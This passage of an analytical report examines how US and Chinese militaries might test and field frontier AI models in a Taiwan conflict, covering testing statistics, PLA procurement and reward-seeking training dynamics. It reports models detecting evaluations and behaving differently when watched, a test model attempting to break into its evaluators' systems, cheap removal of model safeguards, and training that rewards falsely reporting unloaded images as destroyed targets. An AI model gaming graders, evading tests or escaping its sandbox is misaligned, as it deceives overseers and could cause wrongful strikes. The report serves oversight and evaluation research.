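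A company that sued over such an order might win too late. Anthropic won a temporary order in California 17 days after suing, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court did not rule on the case itself until almost seven months after the designation. In a war with China, judges would probably be even more reluctant to intervene.

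Removing refusals in a hurry might also cause technical problems. Developers train a model to refuse some requests as part of the same alignment training that teaches it to follow its users' intentions. Retraining it to refuse less could therefore change other behavior, such as how readily it reports that an image failed to load. No measurements of this effect came out of the dispute, so the possibility is a reason to retest a retrained model but doesn't prove that the model would be worse. If a separate filter is blocking the requests, switching it off is safer in this respect because the model itself stays the same.

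### Who should decide

Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Developers see failures in their own tests that military officers may not know about. If the Pentagon waived its own review during a war, the developer might be the only party that knew about a fault and was willing to object.

But AI companies are unelected and cannot see the classified situation. A rule that prevents an attack on a passenger ferry might also prevent an attack on a troop carrier, allowing it to land. A company could also restrict military use for worse reasons, such as protecting its sales in China. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

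The government has a stronger claim to decide what risks to accept than to settle questions of fact. Voters can remove the officials who decide whether to risk civilian lives to stop an invasion, but being elected doesn't help those officials determine how often a model mistakes a ferry for a troop carrier. An AI company can warn about such errors without claiming a veto over the war, just as a missile maker can warn its customer that a seeker has never worked in fog. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, but the Pentagon's case in court was about trust and control, not about whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

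If Congress set the limits, nobody could object that they came from unelected people. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to do so in the 2027 defense act, as the Senate committee's draft would. A separate bipartisan bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If contractors had to report known faults in their models, a headquarters in a Taiwan war could at least learn of them before giving a model a new task.

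## How militaries test general-purpose models

A supplier can warn the military about faults it has already found in a model, but it doesn't know how the model will perform on the military's own tasks. Militaries use test and evaluation to find out. This is the formal process for deciding whether a system works and is safe enough to field. Militaries developed it for weapons that do one job and stay the same after they leave the factory, but a frontier model can do thousands of jobs, and its supplier may replace it within months.

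### Ordinary test and evaluation

Suppose the US Navy wants a drone that recognizes landing ships. Officers first write down what the drone must do, for example identify nine out of ten landing ships from five kilometers away in rain. Engineers then run developmental tests, flying the drone on a range, comparing the results with the requirements and fixing what fails. Next come operational tests, in which ordinary sailors use the drone in conditions close to combat, perhaps launching it at night from a rolling deck while another team jams it. A drone can meet every specification and still be useless to a tired crew. According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, operational tests show whether a weapon helps in combat.

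Finally, an office outside the program reports on the results. In the Pentagon, this is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which by law oversees operational testing of all major weapons programs. Its independence matters because people who build a weapon tend to explain away its failures, as the Navy's torpedo bureau did in the Second World War.

### What a general-purpose model changes

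The drone has one task, so its testers know what to test. Testers can't list every task for a frontier model, because a staff officer can give it a new one by typing a question. Success at one task also doesn't reliably predict success at another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, some models invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a commander still can't assume that a model that writes good summaries will answer short factual questions correctly.

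Testers also expect the same input to produce the same output. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can summarize a report correctly one day and get the same report wrong the next. Suppose a model that assesses bomb damage leaves out a failed image in 5 percent of its runs on a given case. Testers would need to run that case 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Engineers can switch off the deliberate randomness, but a small change in the wording of a request may still change the answer.

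Test results also apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Kane and Chaudhry call the old approach "test now, deploy forever" and think generative models have made it obsolete. An update that fixes one fault can cause another, so testers have to check each new version.

Finally, unlike a missile seeker, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested, either from the wording of the task or from details that look invented, and it could then behave differently.

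### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers run a model n times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate is below this bound.

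| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures the bound still allows at 1,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 every 100 days |

A model with no failures in 3,000 trials could therefore still fail about once a day in a busy headquarters. The real rate may be much lower than the bound, but the trials can't show that it is. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Testers would then need roughly 4,750 trials in total, with no second failure, to get it back below 1 in 1,000.

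A military could run a language model 3,000 times in an afternoon, though it would never fire 3,000 missiles in a test. Establishing the right answers takes longer. If an analyst needs five minutes to determine what a picture shows, 3,000 pictures take 250 hours. Ten analysts could finish in a little over three working days, which a military could manage even during a war.

However, the trials have to include enough cases where the error that matters could occur. If only 60 of the 3,000 pictures show passenger ferries, a model with a perfect score could still mistake up to about 5 percent of ferries for troop carriers. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes a perfect score on 3,000 pictures of ferries. Ukraine logs that many strikes in half a day and can learn from them, but Taiwan would have to collect most of its examples before a war.

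### When the trials are not independent

The calculation assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the cases the model will meet in use. Testers often break this assumption by writing 30 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. That produces 3,000 trials, but a model that misunderstands a scenario will tend to misunderstand most of its rewordings too. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each scenario has m versions and r measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1, then n trials are worth about

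n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If the model always gets all 100 versions right or all 100 wrong, the trials are worth 30, and the bound is about 10 percent.

An enemy can distort the calculation more, because it can choose the cases the model sees. Suppose a model fails on one picture in 1,000, always because it mistakes a troop carrier with a certain pattern of tarpaulins on deck for a container ship. Once the PLA notices, it can put those tarpaulins on every troop carrier, and the model will then misidentify nearly all of them, even though the original test was sound.

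New conditions have a similar effect even without deliberate deception. If all the test pictures come from peacetime exercises in clear weather, even a million trials without an error put no bound on the failure rate in smoke. The early days of a war over Taiwan would combine smoke, decoys and jammed sensors, so much of the evidence from peacetime tests would apply less well.

### Tests that a model recognizes

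Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. It may have considered the possibility and rejected it, or noticed the test and acted as it would have anyway. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might wonder about being tested just as often in real tasks. Testers can find out only by comparing its guesses in both settings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute examines this ability alongside its tests for sabotage, in which a model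 plays a research assistant at an AI company.

The 96 percent figure weakens the evidence from an alignment test with no failures, and running more trials doesn't solve the problem. If a model recognized all 3,000 trials as tests, the 3/n bound applies only to its behavior when it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI gave this caution when it reported that two earlier Claude models made no unprompted attempt to sabotage safety research.

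Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers reduced a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they increased it. The size of the effect is unclear for newer models. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and concluded that test awareness had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. But the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

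Testers cannot tell whether a model has identified a test just by reading what it writes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the older Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

Bad behavior in a test is still strong evidence of misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count it as an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A model that attacks because it thinks its targets are fictional could make the same mistake in a real war, where its instructions may closely resemble the dramatic scenarios that safety testers write.

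Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for tests of skill. A model can hide an ability, but it can't read a hazy picture better because someone is grading it, although it can cheat. UK AISI treats the amount of cheating it detects in its own tests as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some. In one hacking exercise that a setup error made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Military testers should therefore keep the correct answers off any computer the model can reach.

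### The Pentagon's rules and the 30-day goal

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems requires the government to test a model on data the contractor did not use in training, since a high score might otherwise mean that the model had memorized the answers (Courtney 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). It is harder to guarantee that test data is new to a frontier model, which has learned from a vast amount of public material. Testing on unpublished military images would help.

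Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, also describes the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in particular conditions. This suits frontier models because the argument covers a specific use rather than the whole model. But each service decides how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force has tested a model, the Navy's testers don't have to accept or even read the results. In a Taiwan war, both services might want the same model to sort ships, and they could lose weeks by testing it twice.

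Security officials must separately authorize software before it runs on a military network. Courtney says this routinely takes three to six months or longer, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at 12 to 18 months. Both estimates are far longer than the 30 days in Hegseth's January strategy.

Hegseth's Department of War memorandum directs the Pentagon's AI office to set up a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Kane and Chaudhry call the 30-day goal a deployment mandate, although the memorandum doesn't require commanders to use every new model or specify what the models should be used for. But it also sets no test that a new model must pass within the 30 days.

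Thirty days is enough for a serious test of one narrow job, as the arithmetic for 3,000 pictures shows, but not for testing everything a headquarters might ask a model to do. A sensible way to meet the goal would be to deliver each new model within 30 days but approve its jobs one at a time.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on September 8. The instruction requires Pentagon organizations to identify the risks of each AI capability's particular use, check before deployment that it performs well enough, and keep monitoring it afterward. When developers use AI to write software, they must record which models and versions they used, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

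### What Washington has ordered and delivered

The 2026 defense act required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The framework could reduce duplication between the services. In the White House memorandum that same month, President Trump ordered the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI by about October 3. He also ordered a plan for computing resources by about September 3, which was to include an AI test range if Congress provided the money.

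It is unclear whether officials have delivered the framework, the methods or the plan. The methods may be classified, so the lack of a public version is only weak evidence that anyone missed the deadline. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum gives no office responsibility for making sure AI is reliable and directs no money to the work. Their claim about responsibility is slightly too strong, because the memorandum specifies who must write the test methods, though not who will run the tests. They also note that the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May, without a matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluation.

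A cyber range would let testers study agents that attack networks without endangering real networks, but building a safe one takes time. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people in July. It resumed most of its testing only around October 1, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A similar accident at an American range during a war could halt testing until after the fighting ended.

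### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 45. DefenseScoop reported that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order, which left it with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. POGO adds that Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that the test office's budget would fall by 80 percent.

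GAO found that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee its 173 weapon systems. The office had almost four systems per staff member, up from fewer than two, and some of the staff were administrators. The cuts also fell heavily on the officers who assess individual programs.

Hegseth justified halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office by saying that an internal review had found redundancies. The services still run their own tests, and former officials said that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). A year later, GAO warned of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive, as Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.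 In August 2026 the Pentagon also ended its public reports on weapons testing, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the problem is growing.

The cuts may affect the testing of frontier models less than the testing of weapons. The office mainly oversees programs above certain costs, so it might never have reviewed a model that officers use through a subscription. But a larger program might include such a model, and the office now has fewer people who could notice that a new version of the model had changed how the whole system behaves.

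### What a headquarters could test in days

Suppose a blockade of Taiwan has begun, and an American headquarters receives a new model that can tell troop carriers from civilian ships. The normal tests would take months, but the staff could still learn a good deal about the model within a week.

On the first day, a military could let the model suggest which pictures analysts should open first, but not hide a picture or send coordinates to a weapon. Software permissions should enforce these limits, because a model may not follow written instructions. If the software also records every blocked action, staff will see any attempt by the model to exceed its role, though the records won't show whether its rankings are good.

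For the next three days, the model and the analysts could label the same 500 pictures a day without seeing each other's answers, which gives 1,500 comparisons. If they disagree on 5 percent, a third person has 75 cases to settle, which takes 25 hours at 20 minutes each. This would catch common errors under real wartime conditions, including smoke and new decoys. Because the work is real, the model would also have fewer signs that it was being tested. But the trial would miss errors that the analysts share, such as those from an outdated database, and anything the model would do only if it had more authority. Even 1,500 trials without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 500.

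Throughout, the software should log what the model receives, what it produces, which tools it uses and which version is running. Logs can reveal patterns that no single user would see, such as complete damage reports written after images failed to load. Searching them is difficult, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases where Claude had reached real networks during hacking exercises. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for concrete signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. A headquarters could search its own logs in the same two stages. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that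 many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

Staff need to be able to reverse a model update. They could keep the previous version and run both versions overnight on the same 300 varied cases, which would give them a 95 percent chance of seeing a new fault that affects 1 percent of such cases. If the new version does worse, they can return to the old one within minutes. Giving each update to one headquarters first would keep a missed fault from reaching every headquarters on the same day. Returning to the old version can't undo a strike, and it doesn't help with a fault that both versions have.

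A reserve model from another supplier could take over if the first one failed, and it could also serve as a check. But models learn from similar data and may mislabel the same decoy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Suppose each model mislabels 2 percent of ships. With independent errors, both would be wrong about the same ship 0.04 percent of the time. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong about 1 percent of ships, which is 25 times as many. Disagreement between the models is still an easy way to find pictures that a person should check.

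All of this fits into a week only if the test pictures, the older version and the second model are already on the headquarters' own computers. The staff would have to load them in peacetime, because jamming or damaged cables could block downloads once the war began.

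## How China's military would decide

A PLA headquarters would face the same choice between testing a model and using it immediately, but outsiders know much less about how it would choose. Most of the evidence comes from translated articles by Chinese officers, which show what the PLA lets them publish, and public notices asking companies for bids, which show what PLA units want to buy. Outsiders can only infer from these what would be running on PLA networks on the first day of a war over Taiwan.

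### What "intelligentized" warfare means

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages: mechanization, which brought in advanced machinery; "informatization", which added networks and data; and "intelligentization", which adds AI. Under the PLA's main theory of victory, its forces would paralyze an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that the enemy's forces need to work together. AI would help the PLA find these targets and strike them sooner.

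Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List*. For command, PLA units wanted software that follows the news and social media, predicts where events are heading and helps officers allocate forces. Some PLA writers expect such tools to develop in phases, according to NDU Press (2025). In the first phase, a commander could ask a language model which past wars resemble the current one.

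For targeting, the units mostly wanted help finding, identifying and tracking targets. They asked for programs that combine data from several sensors to follow ships, and programs that pick out submarines from sonar recordings. American ships and submarines approaching Taiwan would be obvious targets.

One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, about twice the width of the Taiwan Strait. Interest in swarms has continued, and McCauley, a former US intelligence officer, analyzes a March 2026 article on winning by quantity from PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. Narrow software could do much of the work of controlling swarms. General-purpose models are more useful for command support and cyber operations. The Pentagon expects them to help write code for cyber operations, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes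 Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025).

### Purchases and actual use

The general-purpose model that PLA units request most often comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.

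By 2026 the requests covered more companies' models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes purchasing records from a report by two US House committees. In January the PLA wanted servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it wanted four Chinese model families to work on an internal network with no internet access, where staff would use them to develop software and agents.

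| Use | What PLA units have asked for | What the public record shows in use |
|---|---|---|
| Command support | Servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system | An "AI commander" in a laboratory |
| Target recognition | Programs that combine sensors to track ships and submarines | No confirmed use of a general-purpose model |
| Drone swarms | Control of more than 80 aircraft; DeepSeek to command uncrewed vehicles | Drone warfare in annual training, with no sign of a language model |
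| Cyber operations | DeepSeek in a network for training hackers | Attacks with Claude by hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state |
| Office and technical work | Zhipu's GLM on an office network; DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records | DeepSeek in the research of a fighter design team |

The last column contains much less evidence than the middle one. The strongest sign of routine use is that the PLA now requires drone warfare training every year instead of treating it as a one-off exercise, according to Asia Society (2026). The House committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

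The same project can also appear twice in the evidence. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a hacker-training network in which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House report quotes the same two phrases from a notice dated July 10. The notices may be for two separate purchases, or the PLA may have advertised the same one again.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA notices that called for DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. That is roughly one notice in 100,000. The PLA's most sensitive projects would not appear there, so its interest may be greater than this share suggests. But most of the requests in the CSET collection have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are experiments. The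 PLA could finish a project that short during a long blockade.

### Reasons to field early

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so hardly anyone in the PLA has commanded troops in combat. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, argues that China has turned to AI war games and planning software as a substitute for experience. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, warns in *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) that relying on these tools may hide problems in training and in cooperation between the services.

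Beijing also seems to doubt its officers' judgment. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Purges have since made the shortage of experience worse. In January 2026 China announced investigations of generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. They were the last men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, normally has seven members but now has only Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector. An inexperienced officer may gain more than a veteran from a good recommendation, but is also less likely to notice a bad one.

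An invasion would leave the PLA little time to test AI models. The first 20,000 or so troops ashore would be most vulnerable before reinforcements landed, and Beijing would want to win before American forces arrived in strength. A model that could find Taiwan's surviving missile launchers would be far more useful to the PLA in the first two days than a month later.

As the attacker, Beijing would probably choose the day an invasion began, an advantage Taipei and Washington would not have. It could finish testing its models first and postpone the landing if an important one failed. This weakens the argument that a short war forces China to use untested models. China would lose the advantage if a blockade grew into a larger war on a date nobody had chosen, or if the first landing went badly and staff started looking for new tools.

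The PLA doesn't need a supplier's consent to use an open model. Once it has copied the model onto an isolated network, the developer can't withdraw it, switch it off or see what officers ask it. Chinese military researchers built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, according to the Jamestown Foundation, although Meta's terms barred military use.

Trained refusals would not stop the PLA either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model. An American developer judged that this model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee's chairmen have a reason to stress the threat because they want tighter limits on Chinese AI, but anyone can download the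 model and test its abilities.

### Reasons to hold back

The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, and a machine that chose its own targets would weaken that control. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, according to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*. The AI "commander" runs simulated wars at a PLA university and is restricted to the laboratory. At the end of 2024, PLA Daily wrote that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

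Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and found that 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025 explicitly gave human commanders the final say over AI. That is a 3.4-fold rise, but articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so such statements grew only slightly faster than coverage of the topic. PLA Daily is also an official newspaper, and its articles can't show what officers would do in combat. Other Chinese military writing is less cautious. A text on air warfare described by The Washington Times (2026) predicts that uncrewed aircraft will fight under the control of AI decision-making systems.

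The Party's desire for control could even lead it to favor AI. A leader who distrusts generals might prefer software that reports directly to the top leadership. Lim interprets the purges and the spending on AI as two responses to the same distrust.

Some PLA writers worry about errors and escalation. Rong and Hu (2025) warn in the PLA Daily article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* that countries will very likely field immature weapons because of the technological gaps between them. They also fear that AI could make people overconfident and reward whoever strikes first. Hu is an insider who was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. But the article is about artificial general intelligence, or AI on par with humans, and the PLA's public discussion has since moved on to practical matters such as how to use DeepSeek.

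Researchers who write about DeepSeek have more specific doubts. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at a PLA artillery and air defense academy wrote that its R1 model is too large for small drones and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The finding about targets is worrying if it came from real trials. But the size comparison raises doubts about the evidence, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same size. The experts, or whoever summarized their work, confused the full models with the smaller versions that DeepSeek also released. Some Chinese claims about military AI may come from people who have read about these models but have not installed them.

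Lim's own worry is that the PLA may give its models bad data. In late 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "fabricated training results". Officers who have watched their superiors disappear in the purges have a reason to report good news. If a model planned a landing from reports that 100 landing craft were ready when only 80 were, it would assign 20,000 troops to ships that can carry 16,000. A better model using the same reports would make the same mistake. PLA Daily often discusses data quality, but Lim found no article that connected the purges to bad data for military AI. The problem is much smaller for software that reads radar or satellite images. A model could even expose some false reports, for example by comparing a unit's claimed hours at sea with the fuel it used.

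The PLA also has no combat footage of its own to train on. It seems to be studying other countries' wars, since it has requested AI that can quickly translate Ukrainian texts and images.

Computing power is scarcer in China than in the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The estimate compares two data centers, not the two countries. According to the introduction to an English translation of Rong and Hu's article, the head of Alibaba's Qwen team said in January 2026 that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

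The shortage of advanced chips would limit some uses much more than others. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US export rules bar from China, to do research with two models, the larger of which had 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 140 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80, so two chips could just fit one copy and 16 could run up to eight. A headquarters would need very few chips to summarize its overnight reports. The shortage would matter more if the PLA wanted to run thousands of cyber agents at once or retrain a large model during a war. Beijing could take over civilian data centers, but then the companies that improve the models would have less computing power for that work.

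Researchers can save computing power by training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese military researchers have done this with outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. A model trained this way may copy the American model's mistakes, so in a war both sides' software could make the same error, such as mislabeling a ferry.

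### Rules, tests and autonomous weapons

China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders don't know who would have to approve an autonomous weapon or whether a commander could skip that approval. The ban on AI commanders does not specify how long an officer must study a model's list of targets before signing it.

In 2024 CSET reported that Chinese defense experts were worried about the PLA's weak standards and its testing and evaluation. Later evaluations of DeepSeek by Chinese defense institutes seem to justify that worry. Cheung and Lau report that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the samples were too small for statistical confidence. They give no figures.

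Chinese researchers who favor wide use of DeepSeek have proposed safeguards such as watermarks and multifactor authentication. These could help against tampering and leaks, but they would not measure how often a model mistakes a passenger ship for a warship. China may have stricter tests that it keeps secret, as may the United States.

At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper of 2022 called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five basic characteristics of them: they are lethal, have no human involvement at any point in their task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any weapons, and a military could avoid it by adding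 a way to stop the weapon after it starts.

The paper describes "acceptable" weapons as those that people can suspend at any time. A PLA drone that lost its link over the strait and then picked its own target would not meet that condition, but it might not have all five features of an unacceptable weapon. It is therefore unclear how China would treat the kind of drone that jamming makes most attractive. The paper's definition also doesn't cover a model that ranks targets for an officer. China's only joint commitment with Washington on military AI, made in 2024, concerns human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

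### What each side assumes about the other

The public notices show only that PLA units have asked for systems that use DeepSeek and that companies have won contracts to build them. American officials sometimes treat such requests as proof of use. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China, for example, wrote that DeepSeek is "now integrated into People’s Liberation Army (PLA) systems".

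A procurement request is weak evidence that the PLA has fielded a system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the PLA has fielded a language model for tracking ships, and then finds a request for one. If such a request would appear 80 percent of the time when the PLA has fielded the model, and 60 percent of the time when it is only experimenting, the estimate should rise to about 36 percent. If a search for the fielded system itself would miss it 90 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate only from 30 to about 28 percent. Military planners prepare for dangers much less likely than that, so they would plan for a PLA model in either case.

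Chinese analysts have better evidence about the United States. They can read Hegseth's order that risks be judged "as if we were at war", and they know that American forces used Claude against Iran. They would be right to expect frontier models in American headquarters from the first day of a war over Taiwan. They are more likely to misjudge how well the models work, because the United States advertises its successes. Rong and Hu warn that it is easy to overestimate an adversary without practical experience of advanced AI, but they end by urging the PLA to guard against a surprise attack that uses it.

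PLA planners who expect American software to find their landing ships within minutes have a reason to cut short the testing of their own software. American analysts may notice the rush and take it as confirmation that China fields AI early, which strengthens the case in Washington for doing the same. Careful testing by either side would not break this cycle if the other side didn't know about it.

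Probasco and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss minimum technical standards for decision-support systems, though they doubt the talks would produce a binding commitment. Each government could at least say which tests a ship-targeting model must pass, such as a trial with civilian ferries, without revealing how well its models perform. However, neither could verify what the other said. The Pentagon has also been moving away from such disclosure, and ended its public reports on weapons testing in August 2026.

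## Misaligned behavior and loss of human control

American and Chinese developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so both militaries could end up with models that pursue a high score instead of the result their users want. Developers have seen versions of this fault in many tests, but it is much less clear how often it would appear in a military headquarters or whether it could lead to a loss of human control.

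### How training can favor the score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This could unintentionally teach a model to report a radar as destroyed when the image of it failed to load. The grader can't visit the bombed site, so it checks that each report is complete and matches the answer on file. If the model admits that the image failed to load, it loses points for an incomplete report. If it guesses "destroyed", it usually matches the file and gets full marks, so training makes guessing more common.

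Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how a habit like this spreads. Let s be 1 for an attempt that shows the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be how many times more likely an update makes that attempt. Then

change in the habit's share = Cov(ω, s)

Biologists use the same formula, called the Price equation, for traits under natural selection. Suppose 20 percent of the reports guess, and one update makes guesses 1.2 times as likely and honest reports 0.95 times as likely. The average of ω × s is 0.24 and the average of s is 0.20. Because ω averages 1, the covariance is the difference between them, 0.04, so guessing rises to 24 percent. After ten updates with the same relative advantage, guessing would reach about 72 percent.

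Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a language model with half a billion parameters as it learned arithmetic. Each question came with an answer suggested by someone else, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely predicted how much the influence of wrong suggestions changed during training. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the model was too small to show how strong the mechanism is in a frontier model.

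Guessing "destroyed" helps with only one kind of task, while working out what the grader wants helps with nearly all of them. If a developer runs 1,000 updates spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, training can reinforce the guess about ten times and reasoning about the grader nearly 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that with enough variety in the tasks, such reasoning can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

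In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a more general framework that describes numerically which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods. It could help developers find the cause of an unwanted trait, but it doesn't show that any model on a military network has one.

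Doing what the user intended and seeking a high score both work across many tasks, and they score equally well wherever the grader is right. Seeking the score does better only where the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that training will produce models that seek the score. Saying that a model "seeks" something also need not mean that it wants anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses motivations only to predict what a model will do.

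### The o3 experiments

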